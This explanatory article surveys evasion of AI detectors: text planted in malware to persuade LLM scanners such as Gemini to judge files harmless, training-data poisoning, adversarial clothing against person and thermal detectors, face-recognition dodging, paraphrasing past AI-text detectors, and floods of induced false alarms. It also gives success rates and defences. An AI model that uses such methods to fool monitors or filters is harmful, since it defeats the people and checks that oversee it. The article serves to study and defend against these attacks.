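| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 35 | 15 of 35 | 3 of 40 |

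Ordering Gemini to call the file harmless failed for all 35 files. A vague claim of academic use worked for 40% of them, and a story that explained the suspicious features worked for 83%, even before the researchers adjusted other details to match it. The attack worked less well on the Linux files, many of which resembled malware for hijacking internet-connected devices and were hard to pass off as security products.

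The middle column probably overstates the effect on GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Choi and colleagues chose the 35 files based on Gemini's original verdicts, so the other two models may have rated some of them as merely suspicious before the attack. But a lower rating can help an attacker even if it isn't "harmless", because analysts with a long queue usually start with the most serious alerts.

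Telling Gemini to distrust a file's description of itself cut the number of harmless verdicts from 29 to 15 in a repeat of the test. Choi and colleagues conclude that scanning software should check such claims separately. For example, it can verify a file's digital signature, which shows who issued the file, and tell the model whether the claimed maker signed it. They didn't test this defence. They also didn't run the altered files, although their changes didn't touch the program's code.

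For refusals, Cohen advises that a scanner treat a missing answer as an unfinished check and send the file to another tool or a person. It should also treat text aimed at an AI reviewer as a warning sign, since ordinary software has little reason to contain any. That would catch the orders and the forbidden subjects, but it might miss a well-written false product description, which looks much more like something a real program would include.

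### Defences and how attackers respond

Retraining a filter on disguised examples teaches it to recognise them, but it also gives attackers a way to influence the training data. Košťál and Jureček added disguised malware with false "harmless" labels to a detector's training set. When these files made up 0.5% of the set, the share of disguised malware that evaded the retrained detector rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. A real attacker would also have to get the false labels accepted. This may be possible where a company labels files by what existing antivirus products report, because a file that evades those products could be labelled harmless automatically. According to Arp and colleagues, this way of labelling files is common in research.

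Layered checks make the attacker solve several problems at once. Suppose a file scanner misses 50% of disguised malware and a second system, which monitors what programs do, misses 20%. If the misses are independent, 10% gets past both, but if everything that gets past the second system also gets past the first, 20% does, and the file scanner adds nothing. A single change can also affect unrelated systems. When Choi and colleagues added their false description to 39 files that Windows Defender had detected, Defender missed 10 of them. The extra material changed the patterns Defender looks for in the files, even though Defender doesn't interpret the description.

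Behaviour monitoring is useful because attackers can't easily give up the malicious act itself. A program that encrypts a victim's files for ransom has to open and change them, whatever text its author has added to the program. Attackers respond by surrounding the act with harmless activity, as in *Tarallo*, or by running their code inside trusted software. Yuan and colleagues found that the second approach worked particularly well, because the security products judged the malicious code by its host's reputation.

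A designer can also make the filter depend on features that are hard to change. Lowd and Meek showed that when a filter adds up weighted features and an attacker can adjust each feature by any amount, the easiest attack changes only one feature, the one with the most weight relative to the effort of changing it. The designer should therefore give little weight to anything an attacker can add without effort.

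In the spam example, the filter could ignore innocent words. Replacing "free" would then lower the score only to 3.7, still above the threshold, so the spammer would have to remove "pills". The minimum cost of disguising the message would rise from 2.5 to 10. But a pharmacist's message to a colleague about an order of free pills for a seminar would also score 5.5, and the filter would block it however many innocent words it contained.

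## Hiding people, objects and AI-made media from detectors

A burglar trying to get past an AI camera looks for the easiest disguise that works, like a spammer trying to get past a filter. But the burglar controls only what he wears or carries, and the camera films him from changing angles and distances.

### How a printed pattern hides a person

A person detector scores many overlapping candidate boxes in each image. YOLOv2, a popular detector in 2019, divides the image into cells 32 pixels wide and proposes five boxes for each cell. An image 416 pixels square has 13 × 13 cells, and therefore 845 boxes. For each box, the model estimates the position and size, the probability that the box contains any object, and the probability that the object belongs to each class, such as person or dog.

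Suppose a detector assigns the box around a burglar a 0.9 probability of containing an object and a 0.95 probability that the object is a person. The product is 0.855, so a system with a threshold of 0.4 raises an alert. If a pattern on his chest lowers the object probability to 0.3, the product falls to 0.285 and the system doesn't raise one. The pattern also has to lower the scores of neighbouring boxes, since any of them could trigger the alert.

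*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) describes a patch about 40 centimetres square, designed to hide people from the object detector YOLOv2. A program pasted the patch onto people in photographs and repeatedly adjusted its pixels to reduce the detector's highest object score in each picture. YOLOv2 then found only 26% of the people it had found before, compared with 87% when the patch was random noise. It still found 78% when the patch was designed to lower only the "person" probability.

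Those figures come from digitally edited photographs. A printed patch also hid people on video, but Thys and colleagues gave no success rate for it. The person had to hold it in the right place, and it worked poorly on detectors with a different design.

Later researchers put the patterns on clothes. *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019) reports tests on people walking outdoors, in which a new shirt design evaded detection 47% of the time, compared with 17% for a shirt printed with the earlier patch. The success rate could drop sharply when the camera angle changed, so Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, covered whole garments with a repeating pattern.

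### Clothing against current detectors

Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *AdvTiles*, tested the 2019 patch on a simulated person in street scenes. It hid the person from YOLOv5 in 12.6% of images, about the same as random camouflage (12.8%). Repeating the patch over all the clothing raised its success rate to 62.1%, so its small size explained much of its weakness.

The researchers' own camouflage hid the person from YOLOv5 in 97.5% of images and averaged 86.2% across several detectors. But distance weakened it:

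| Clothing | Hidden at 3 m | Hidden at 6 m | Hidden at 9 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 patch | 1.4% | 13.9% | 28.1% |
| Random camouflage | 16.8% | 30.1% | 32.2% |
| New camouflage | 95.9% | 93.0% | 60.8% |

Random camouflage did better at 9 metres than at 3, probably because a small, distant person is harder to detect anyway. Some of the new camouflage's success at 9 metres therefore did not come from its design. Other tests cover even shorter distances. The printed patch in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres, but a security camera on a building may be much further away.

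The wearer also has to guess which detector the camera uses. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) describes the usual approach, a transfer attack, which uses a pattern designed against one detector to fool another. Camouflage that Wang and colleagues designed for YOLOv8 hid the person from YOLO26, a 2026 detector, 63.2% of the time and from FCOS, an older detector, 97.2% of the time.

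Results for the same clothing can vary widely between tests. *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (2023) reports 86% success for its camouflage when worn by real people. The same design scored 74% in the *AdvTiles* simulations and 41% in another team's simulations with raised cameras. The three tests used different detectors, so the camera angle explains only part of the difference.

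### Staying hidden on video and from several sensors

A burglar has to evade detection the whole time he is on camera, since one detection can alert a guard. Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, designed a shirt, trousers and hat to hide the wearer from detectors throughout a walk. In 200 real video clips, the detector YOLOv3 missed the wearer in 86% of frames on average, but only 40% of clips had no detections.

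The outfit worked much less well without the hat. The detector then missed the wearer in 62% of frames, and it failed to find the wearer at any point in only 12.5% of clips. The full outfit also worked on detectors that Zhou and colleagues had not used to design it, which missed the wearer in 63% to 84% of frames.

If a burglar has a 40% chance of passing each camera unseen, and the cameras' errors are independent, he has about a 6% chance of passing three unseen. Similar cameras running the same model would probably make similar errors, which would improve his chances. Adding a different type of sensor, such as a thermal camera, should help the defender more than adding another similar camera, because a pattern of colours doesn't change how much heat a person gives off.

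Attackers have also started to design clothing that evades thermal detectors. The clothing in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) hid its wearers from the YOLOv9 detector on a thermal camera 80% of the time indoors and 77% outdoors. Clothes with a random thermal pattern succeeded 27% and 23% of the time, and ordinary clothes 7% and 8%. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) describes clothes that evaded several detectors that combine visible and thermal images.

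Surveillance software also tracks people across frames, much as driving software tracks objects. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, argue that success in single frames is therefore weak evidence that an attack would defeat a whole surveillance system. They add that an attacker may not need to disappear, because if the software confuses two people's tracks, it may follow the wrong person.

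Defences work well against patches that weren't designed to beat them. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested 11 defences against 13 patch attacks. They measured average precision, which combines how many people a detector finds with how often its detections are wrong. The attacks reduced it to 31% on average, and the best defence, which removes suspicious parts of the image, raised it to 77%. Attackers who knew the defence could still overcome much of its protection.

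Clothing is harder to defend against because it covers more of the body. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues made a shirt and trousers that hid the wearer from an undefended detector in 96% of images. When they protected the detector with each of nine defences in turn, the same clothes still hid the wearer in more than 64% of images. They tested the clothes on only two people. They also included defended detectors when designing the pattern, so an attacker who didn't know the defences might do worse.

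### Avoiding recognition and impersonating someone

A face-recognition system turns each face into a list of numbers and reports a match if the similarity between two lists exceeds a threshold. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) distinguishes dodging, in which people avoid being recognised as themselves, from impersonation, in which they try to pass as somebody else.

Suppose the match threshold is 0.4, two photographs of the same woman have a similarity of 0.7, and photographs of strangers have a similarity near 0. To dodge, she has to cause a miss by lowering her similarity to her own stored photograph from 0.7 to below 0.4. To impersonate a particular stranger, she has to cause a false match by raising her similarity to that person from near 0 to above 0.4. Raising the threshold to 0.6 would make dodging easier and impersonation harder.

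Dodging and impersonation also require different access. A dodger can prepare with her own photographs and a substitute model, and hope that the result transfers to the real system. An impersonator needs information about the target's face or about how the system scores it. The criminals who got past a Chinese tax system's face check had to pass as other people, so dodging would not have helped them.

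Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking High Confidence*, tested an attack by an impersonator who has no photograph of the target and doesn't know how the model works, but can submit up to 100 faces and see the resulting scores. The attack succeeded 92.8% of the time against Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service, at a threshold of 99 out of 100, the minimum Amazon recommends for law enforcement. An earlier attack with the same number of queries succeeded only 13.9% of the time at a threshold of 90.

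A strict threshold is therefore not enough if outsiders can see precise scores. Hiding the scores would remove the information this attack depends on. The attack produces an image file, which is probably easier to use in an online identity check than at an airport gate, where the camera films a live face.

People also use dodging to protect their privacy. Some tools make small changes to photographs before people post them, so that companies collecting the pictures can't match them to a name. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) found in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* that published tests often exaggerate the protection because they feed the whole photograph to the face recognition model. Real systems first find the face, straighten it and crop the picture, which resamples the image and can weaken the changes.

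With realistic processing, one standard method's success fell from 54.8% to 24.3%. The researchers' own earlier method fell only from 92.9% to 86.0%, but it lost between 20% and 69% of its protection on three newer models it wasn't designed for. Designing the changes to allow for the straightening step restored much of the protection. But a company can rerun its search with a better model, and people can't update photographs that others have already copied.

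Parlayıcı and colleagues also found that many studies reuse thresholds that are too low for their tests. The thresholds should allow false matches in 1% of cases but allowed 2.3% to 5.4% on whole photographs. Low thresholds make dodging look harder and impersonation look easier than they would be at the correct threshold.

### Camouflage and decoys in war

Armies want to hide real equipment and make the enemy see equipment that isn't there. Comiter's Belfer Center report compares attacks on military AI to the inflatable tanks the Allies used before D-Day, which helped convince German commanders that the invasion would come at Calais. Those decoys had to look like tanks to a person, but a decoy for an AI system may only need the patterns that the model associates with a tank. A human analyst who checked the image could still spot the decoy.

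Distance makes camouflage against aerial detection harder. If each pixel of an aerial image covers 10 centimetres of ground, a patch 40 centimetres square fills only 16 pixels. A 15-metre aircraft is 150 pixels long, which leaves enough pixels for a pattern that covers much of the aircraft. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) describes work that adapted the 2019 person patch to hide military equipment from aerial detection.

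Militaries have shown interest in this work. The *AdvTiles* team includes researchers from the Chinese Academy of Military Science. At a conference covered by the defence news site Breaking Defense, Mike Kramer of the Pentagon's office for countering improvised threats called enemy autonomy "an attack surface". At the same event, Shane Shaneman of Carnegie Mellon University recommended changing models constantly so that an enemy can't study a fixed target.

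An army may have better access than a burglar does to the detector it wants to fool. According to the Belfer Center report, it could capture a drone carrying the model and design an attack with full knowledge of that model. It might then save the attack for an important battle, because each use gives the enemy a chance to notice. None of these works records an army hiding a real target from an enemy's AI in combat.

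### Protection from surveillance

Comiter's main example of evasion as self-protection concerns Uighur Muslims in China's Xinjiang region, whom the authorities track with face recognition. He argues that glasses that defeat this tracking could protect their religious freedom. Al-Maliki, Qayyum and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good*, argue more generally that such attacks are neutral tools whose effects depend on context and intent.

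But Comiter also notes that a kidnapper could wear the same glasses at a petrol station while police search thousands of video streams for him. Publishing a defence would help American companies, but it would also help the governments that dissidents are hiding from.

Technology for evading face recognition probably helps a kidnapper more than a Uighur trying to avoid surveillance. The kidnapper needs it for one trip and can choose the time and route, while a Uighur who passes cameras every day has to avoid recognition every time. An outfit that works on 99% of days will fail on three or four days a year, and once police know what it looks like, they can arrest people for wearing it. Criminals also have simpler options, such as a mask or a stolen car, so banning research on evasion would hurt them less than it would hurt people who want to keep their photographs out of a face database.

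### Detectors of AI-made text, images, audio and video

People who pass off AI-made material as human work face another type of detector. Some text detectors measure how predictable each word is to a language model, because AI text tends to use more predictable words than human text. Others are classifiers trained on examples of both. A developer can also add a watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice that its own software can recognise later. Detectors for images, audio and video look for traces of the generating process, such as unusual textures, unnatural frequencies in a voice or lips that don't match the sound.

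These traces can disappear in ordinary use. Social networks compress and resize pictures, people film videos playing on a screen, and background noise covers a cloned voice. New generators also leave traces different from those a detector learned. Chandra and colleagues measured the combined effect in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, a 2025 benchmark of 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated online.

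Detectors can be compared by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random genuine item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. On Deepfake-Eval-2024, a benchmark of deepfakes that circulated online in 2024, the AUC of leading open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on older benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better but were still less accurate than human forensic analysts.

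Rewording has a similar effect on text. Krishna and colleagues showed in 2023 that paraphrasing cut DetectGPT's detection rate for AI text from 70.3% to 4.6%, with the detector set to wrongly flag 1% of human text. In *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025), Cheng and colleagues used one detector to guide the rewording. This reduced detection rates across a range of detectors by an average of 88% at the same false-alarm rate.

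Some commercial text detectors do much better. In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tested three of them and found that one, Pangram, almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse. It stayed accurate on very short passages and on text from tools that people use to make AI writing seem human. But those tools weren't tuned to evade Pangram, so a guided attack like Cheng and colleagues' might still work. Both studies used older language models than today's.

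### The limit on detection

Sadasivan and colleagues argued in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) that no detector can do well if AI text becomes statistically close enough to human text. They measured closeness by total variation distance (TV), which is the largest difference, across all possible sets of texts, between the probability that a person's text falls in the set and the probability that the model's does. TV is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if the two sources never produce the same text.

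A detector's alerts also define a set of texts. The share of AI text it catches can therefore exceed its false-alarm rate by at most TV. If TV is 0.1 and the detector gives false alarms on 1% of human text, it can catch at most 11% of AI text. Averaging this limit over all false-alarm rates gives the bound:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.595 |
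| 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 0.9 | 0.995 |

The bound holds for every detector, but it doesn't determine the size of TV, the total variation distance between AI and human text. A better model's writing isn't necessarily closer to human writing. Developers train chatbots to be clear and helpful, which can give them a recognisable style, and a watermark is designed to increase TV. Paraphrasing can reduce TV again, and Sadasivan and colleagues found that it also weakened watermarks.

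Chakraborty and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, also from 2023, that small differences add up over many samples. Suppose 55% of a model's posts contain some feature, such as a certain sentence structure, compared with 45% of human posts, and the posts don't differ in any other way. TV for a single post is then 0.1. A detector that sees many independent posts from one account can flag the account if the feature appears in more than half of them.

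| Posts from the account | Approximate rate of each error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 100 | 16% |
| 400 | 2% |
| 900 | 0.1% |

The number of samples needed grows roughly with 1/TV², so halving the distance requires about four times as many posts. A longer text can also help, but its sentences depend on each other, so each adds less information than an independent post would.

A platform looking for a propaganda account may have hundreds of posts to examine, but a teacher may have only one short essay. The propagandist can spread the posts over many accounts or mix in posts written by people. The platform then has to work out which accounts belong together before it can combine their posts as evidence.

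## How induced false alarms make a detector useless to its operator

An attacker can defeat a detector by setting it off with harmless events, without hiding anything from it. If this happens often enough, checking the alerts takes more effort than it is worth, and the operator has a reason to ignore them or switch the detector off.

### From false alarms to a shutdown

The attack can go through six steps:

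1. The attacker creates harmless events that look like threats to the detector, such as ordinary files with features common in malware.
2. The detector reports them.
3. People spend time reviewing the alerts and find nothing.
4. They check later alerts less carefully, raise the threshold, or tell the detector to ignore that kind of event.
5. If the alarms continue, the operator switches the detector off.
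6. The attacker, or somebody else, carries out a real attack that the detector would have caught.

Someone preparing a real attack may be able to skip step 5, because careless reviewing can be enough to let the attack through.

### When a detector stops paying for itself

Suppose a company's detector checks 10,000 events a day, 5 of which are real threats. It catches 90% of the threats, or 4.5 a day on average, and gives false alarms on 0.1% of the harmless events, or about 10 a day. Each alert costs $20 in analyst time to review, and each threat caught saves $1,000. An attacker then causes another 250 false alarms a day.

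| | Ordinary day | With 250 induced false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Threats caught | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| False alarms | 10 | 260 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 31% | 1.7% |
| Cost of reviews | $290 | $5,290 |
| Savings from threats caught | $4,500 | $4,500 |
| Net benefit | $4,210 | −$790 |

The detector catches as many threats as before, but the company now loses $790 a day by running it, so switching it off can be rational.

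Reviewing alerts pays only if p × v > c, where p is the share of alerts that are real, v is the value of catching a threat and c is the cost of a review. Here c / v is 2%, so the attacker needs to push p below 2%, which takes 211 induced alarms a day. Reviewing only some of the alerts doesn't help, because each review costs $20 and saves $17 on average. If the analysts have time for 50 alerts and pick them at random, they will find, on average, less than one of the 4.5 threats.

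In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector because real intrusions are rare. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the dilemma operators then face: acting on every alert is expensive, but ignoring the alerts makes the detector useless.

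The result depends heavily on the value of a caught threat. If that value were $1,200 instead of $1,000, the company would still do better to keep the detector on. An operator who suspects that somebody is causing the alarms on purpose has reason to expect a more serious attack, and so should value the next real alert more highly.

Some operators keep going with a far lower share of real alerts. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) cites measurements from one security operations centre, a team that monitors an organisation's security alerts. It received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and only 0.01% came from true attacks. At $20 a review, finding one attack would cost about $200,000. That might be worth paying to prevent a major breach, but reviewing every alert would cost $480,000 on even the quietest day, so the centre almost certainly didn't check them all by hand.

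### Reactions short of a shutdown

Analysts with too many alerts suppress whole types of alert, skim the queue by severity and rely too heavily on the severity scores their tools assign, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026). Each habit leaves a blind spot that an attacker can use. The survey defines alert fatigue as the point at which at least one of three measures exceeds what the organisation can tolerate: the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision, or the drop in analysts' accuracy over a shift.

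*CORTEX* (2025) cites the breach of the US retailer Target as an example of the danger of too much noise. Security products issued alerts about the attack but did not stop it. An attacker did not cause the noise at Target, so the case supports only the later steps of the chain.

An operator can also write an exclusion, which stops a rule from raising alerts in a particular situation. In 2022, for example, the maintainers of one public rule found that upgrades of Microsoft's Defender antivirus kept triggering it. They stopped the rule from alerting on any action by a machine account, as opposed to a person's account. This removed the false alarms, but the rule now also ignores an attacker who acts through a machine account.

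Dhananjeyan and U studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, the public collection that contains this rule. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in place after three years. Of the exclusions based on a file's name or location, 64.1% would cover any program with the right filename, even one without special privileges. An attacker who provokes such an exclusion could therefore gain a lasting blind spot while the detector stays on. But the study covers exclusions from all causes and does not show that an attacker has ever provoked one.

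Some systems discount frequent alerts automatically. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested several on a simulated company network. One method calculates the weight of an alert as:

w = s / (1 + f / 10)

Here s is the alert's original score and f is the number of times its rule fires per day. An alert with a score of 0.9 has a weight of 0.82 if its rule fires once a day, but only 0.03 if it fires 300 times a day.

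This discounting greatly reduced false alarms, but it failed when harmless events became common. When the simulated company installed 300 harmless new programs a day, the detector caught only 5% of attacks that used new malicious programs, down from 70%. No attacker planned those installations, but someone who could cause enough similar events could presumably get the same result without having to exhaust the analysts.

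### Flooding intrusion detectors

Programs built to set off intrusion detection systems (IDSs) were circulating by 2001. Mutz, Vigna and Kemmerer (2003) call them "IDS stimulators" and list four: Snot, Stick, PCP and IDSwakeup. Researchers could also use them to test detectors.

*Fun with Packets* (Giovanni), in which Stick's creator explains the tool's purpose, describes flooding as an attack on the people who support intrusion detection, not on the network. Organisations hire just enough staff to handle a normal number of alarms, so a flood leaves them unable to find the real ones.

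Stick exploited two features of Snort, a free intrusion detector. Snort's rules were public, so Stick could use them to generate network packets that matched. Snort also examined each packet by itself, so a packet could trigger an alarm even when it belonged to no real connection and the receiving computer would have discarded it.

In Giovanni's account, Stick caused over 450 alarms within two seconds and kept the detector's computer so busy that it did not respond to the command to stop. At that rate, Stick would produce the 211 false alarms in the earlier example in about one second. The alarms appeared to come from addresses all over the internet, so blocking a few senders would not have helped.

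One commercial detector shut down without any operator fatigue. *Re: Stick DOS* (Cortez, 2001), a message from Stick's author to a security mailing list, reports that version 5.5 of ISS RealSecure turned itself off because of an error during testing.

Giovanni also anticipated that attackers could exploit a detector that learns to give frequent anomalies a lower priority. An attacker can flood it with false anomalies until it treats them as normal, then carry out a similar real attack. MITRE's *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data* extends flooding to AI agents whose actions people have to review.

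### Red herrings and allergy attacks

By 2006, researchers were building programs that analyzed samples of a new computer worm and generated a rule, or signature, to block it. Attackers could influence these rules because they had written the material the programs learned from.

Newsome, Karp and Song, in *Paragraph* (2006), described two such attacks. In a red herring attack, the worm's author adds irrelevant features to early copies of the worm. The program includes those features in its signature, so later copies without them get through. The researchers estimated that a worm the program could otherwise have stopped after it infected 0.5% of vulnerable computers could infect 33% with this attack. Red herring attacks cause misses, unlike a later attack with almost the same name, which causes false alarms.

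In an inseparability attack, the attacker fills a worm with features that also appear in ordinary traffic, so any signature will often miss the worm or often raise false alarms. The training samples can all be correctly labelled, so careful labelling alone is not a defence.

*Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) showed how an attacker can trick the signature program into writing signatures that match legitimate traffic, which the network's defences then block. *Advanced Allergy Attacks* (2007) presented two versions that got past an obvious remedy, which is to check each new signature against a collection of normal traffic before using it. These versions blocked between 10% and 100% of requests to CNN, Amazon and Google.

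An allergy attack makes the system block legitimate traffic automatically, without human review. This does immediate damage and gives the operator a strong reason to turn off automatic blocking.

*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes similar attacks that make language models' safety filters reject legitimate requests. The attacker either adds text to a user's prompts or poisons the training data. Inspecting the user's software and configuration files can reveal the added text.

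### Poisoning a spam filter

The SpamBayes attack that Barreno and colleagues discussed in 2010 comes from an experiment by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). They assumed that an attacker could send email that the victim would later use to retrain the filter. The attacker's messages contain many words that are common in legitimate mail. The victim correctly labels the messages as spam, and the filter learns to associate those words with spam.

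SpamBayes starts by giving each word a score:

score = s / (s + h)

Here s is the share of spam messages that contain the word, and h is the share of legitimate messages that do. Suppose the training data has 5,000 messages of each kind, and "invoice" appears in 10 legitimate messages and no spam, so its score is 0. After the attacker sends 101 messages containing the word, s is 101 / 5,101, or about 2%, while h is still 0.2%, so the score rises to 0.91.

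Common words are harder to manipulate. If "meeting" appears in 500 legitimate messages and 50 spam messages, the same attack raises its score only from 0.09 to 0.23. But a single attack message can contain tens of thousands of words, so it can affect nearly all the rare words in a person's mail at once.

Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on real email. With 101 attack messages added to 10,000 training messages, the filter marked so much legitimate mail as "spam" or "unsure" that they judged most users would gain nothing from keeping it on. They expected victims to see more spam, either because they disabled the filter or because they searched through the filtered mail. They did not test how real users would react.

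The attack was larger than the 1% figure suggests because the messages were very long. At 2% of the training set, they contained over six times as many words as all the original mail combined. Limiting message length would make the attack harder, although attackers who knew more about the victim's mail could use a shorter list of words.

The study also tested a focused attack, which blocks one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. An attacker who knew most of the words in the message could keep it out of the inbox 90% of the time.

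One of their defences tests how each new message affects the filter's accuracy and leaves very harmful messages out of the training data. This greatly reduced the effect of the broad attack, but testing every message takes computing time. The other defence, which adjusts the filter's thresholds to fit the data, had clearer limitations.

### The RedHerring attack

In *RedHerring Attack*, Rusert (2025) designed false alarms specifically to make people distrust a detector. Rusert assumes a website where an AI classifier screens each post and an AI detector looks for signs that somebody has altered the text to fool the classifier. A moderator reviews any post that the detector flags.

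A spammer might want the website to drop the detector because it catches disguised spam. The spammer sends harmless messages that trigger the detector. Each time, the moderator finds a harmless message that the classifier has labelled correctly. After enough false alarms, the website may abandon the detector, and the spammer can go back to disguising spam.

An altered text has to meet three conditions:

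- The detector reports an attack.
- The classifier still gives the right label.
- The text keeps its original meaning for a human reader.

If the classifier gave the wrong label, the warning would be justified and the moderator would have reason to trust the detector. If the meaning changed, the moderator might blame the classifier or conclude that the detector had found a real attack.

Rusert's program finds the words that most affect the classifier's label and uses a language model to suggest words to add beside them. It looks for an addition that triggers the detector without changing the label. When it changed "feel fresh" to "feel more fresh" in one film review, the classifier was still 93% confident in the right label, but the detector reported an attack with 80% confidence.

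Rusert tested the attack on news articles and three sets of film reviews, using several classifiers and three detectors (WDR, FGWS and UAPAD). The table shows the average drop in each detector's accuracy, in percentage points. None of these texts was meant to fool the classifier, so each drop is also a rise in the false-alarm rate.

| Texts | WDR | FGWS | UAPAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News articles | 26.4 | 48.4 | 45.3 |
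| IMDB reviews | 20.3 | 71.2 | 20.5 |
| Rotten Tomatoes reviews | 53.5 | 70.1 | 48.9 |
| SST-2 reviews | 54.5 | 59.7 | 41.3 |

The classifiers' accuracy stayed the same or improved, with average gains of 3 to 8 points depending on the detector. An automatic similarity measure suggested that most altered texts stayed close to the originals, though less so for the short SST-2 reviews. The attack worked best on short texts, where one extra word makes more difference.

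Before the attack, the detectors already wrongly flagged between 8% and 51% of unaltered texts, depending on the detector, the classifier and the dataset. The operator of a busy website would struggle to have people check even 8% of its posts, so they might abandon these detectors without an attack.

In a separate check, three people read 40 texts of each type, along with the classifier's label and the detector's verdict for each text. They judged whether somebody had altered the text to fool the classifier.

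| Type of text | How often the readers agreed with the detector |
|---|---|
| Altered by RedHerring | 41% |
| Altered by an ordinary attack on the classifier | 67% |
| Unaltered | 87% |

The readers disagreed with the detector most often on the RedHerring texts, which is the attack's goal. But with only 40 texts of each type, each percentage could easily be off by about 15 points, and the readers agreed with each other only moderately. They also judged texts one at a time and could not switch the detector off, so the experiment measures disagreement rather than a gradual loss of trust.

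The attacker also needs to send many queries to both systems and see their confidence scores, which a real website would have little reason to reveal. The main tests used classifiers from 2018 and 2019. Rusert argues that better classifiers would make the attack easier, because they would be more likely to still give the right label. The attack succeeded with T5, a somewhat newer language model, on two of the datasets. But he didn't test newer kinds of detector, such as a modern language model that reads a post and explains why it looks suspicious.

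### The confidence check

Rusert's defence ignores the detector when the classifier is very confident. An ordinary attack tends to lower the classifier's confidence, while RedHerring leaves it high. With a cut-off of 90%, the "feel more fresh" review would no longer raise an alert, because the classifier was 93% confident.

On news articles, the check raised FGWS's average accuracy on RedHerring texts from 34.9% to 82.6%, but FGWS's accuracy on ordinary attacks fell from 96.8% to 88.9%. A website that adopts the check would therefore avoid most of the induced false alarms but miss 11.1% of ordinary attacks instead of 3.2%. An attacker who knows about the check could also look for disguises that make the classifier confidently wrong, since the website would then ignore the detector.

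Training a detector on RedHerring texts helped much less. In tests on film reviews, the extra training raised WDR's accuracy against a new round of the attack from 2.8–11.0% to 11.6–16.4%.

### Limiting and grouping alerts

An operator can limit how many alerts one sender or account can trigger. In the earlier example, a limit of 10 a day would force the attacker to use 22 accounts to produce 211 false alarms. This works well if accounts are expensive or slow to create, but it would have done little against Stick's false addresses. A strict limit can also hide a real attack that comes from an account that has already reached it.

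Limiting the number of reviews controls costs, but detection then depends on how well the system ranks its alerts. Canale simulated a team that opened only the ten highest-ranked case files each day. The team found 46% of the attacks with the best ranking method, and 21% and 25% with two others.

Grouping lets an analyst review related alerts together. If the company in the example grouped the 250 induced alarms into 10 cases, it would have about 25 reviews a day instead of 265. Those reviews would cost about $490, and the detector would be well worth running again. But the system may group a real attack with the decoys, and an analyst may then close them all at once.

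In Canale's simulation, simple rules that looked at one event at a time found 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. A system that combined signals about linked people, devices and programs found 71% of attacks and raised 19 false alarms a day. This system needs accurate records of who owns what. When Canale removed the list of devices and their owners, its false alarms rose by 64%.

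### Independent confirmation

A second source of evidence can show whether an alert reflects a real threat. Giovanni recommended this remedy for Stick, and ITmedia's *SnortへのDoSアタックを回避するには* explains how Snort adopted it. TCP requires a connection, so operators could set Snort to report suspicious TCP traffic only after it detected a completed connection or traffic in both directions. This eliminated Stick's false TCP alerts.

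Tracking connections takes memory and processing power, and the check doesn't cover traffic that needs no connection. Giovanni also found two detectors that already checked connections, but both missed many other attacks.

In *Re: Patch for stick* (Roesch, 2001), Snort's creator doubted that the maker of RealSecure had gone this far, and wrote that it had probably just stopped Stick from crashing its product. He thought recognising quirks in Stick's packets could also be enough for a closed-source product, because attackers couldn't read its code. Snort's code was public, so it needed a defence that would still work after attackers had studied it.

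A second detector can produce false alarms too. In Canale's test with 300 new programs a day, a model that examined the programs' contents restored detection to 95%, with at most about 5 false alarms a day. But when the harmless programs came from software-building tools the model hadn't seen in training, it produced 57 to 539 false alarms a day.

### Cheaper reviews with AI

AI can also make reviewing alerts much cheaper. In Canale's simulation, language models reviewed alerts for less than a cent each and removed about 90% of the false alarms. But they also wrongly dismissed every alert for 31% to 44% of the attacks that the system had detected.

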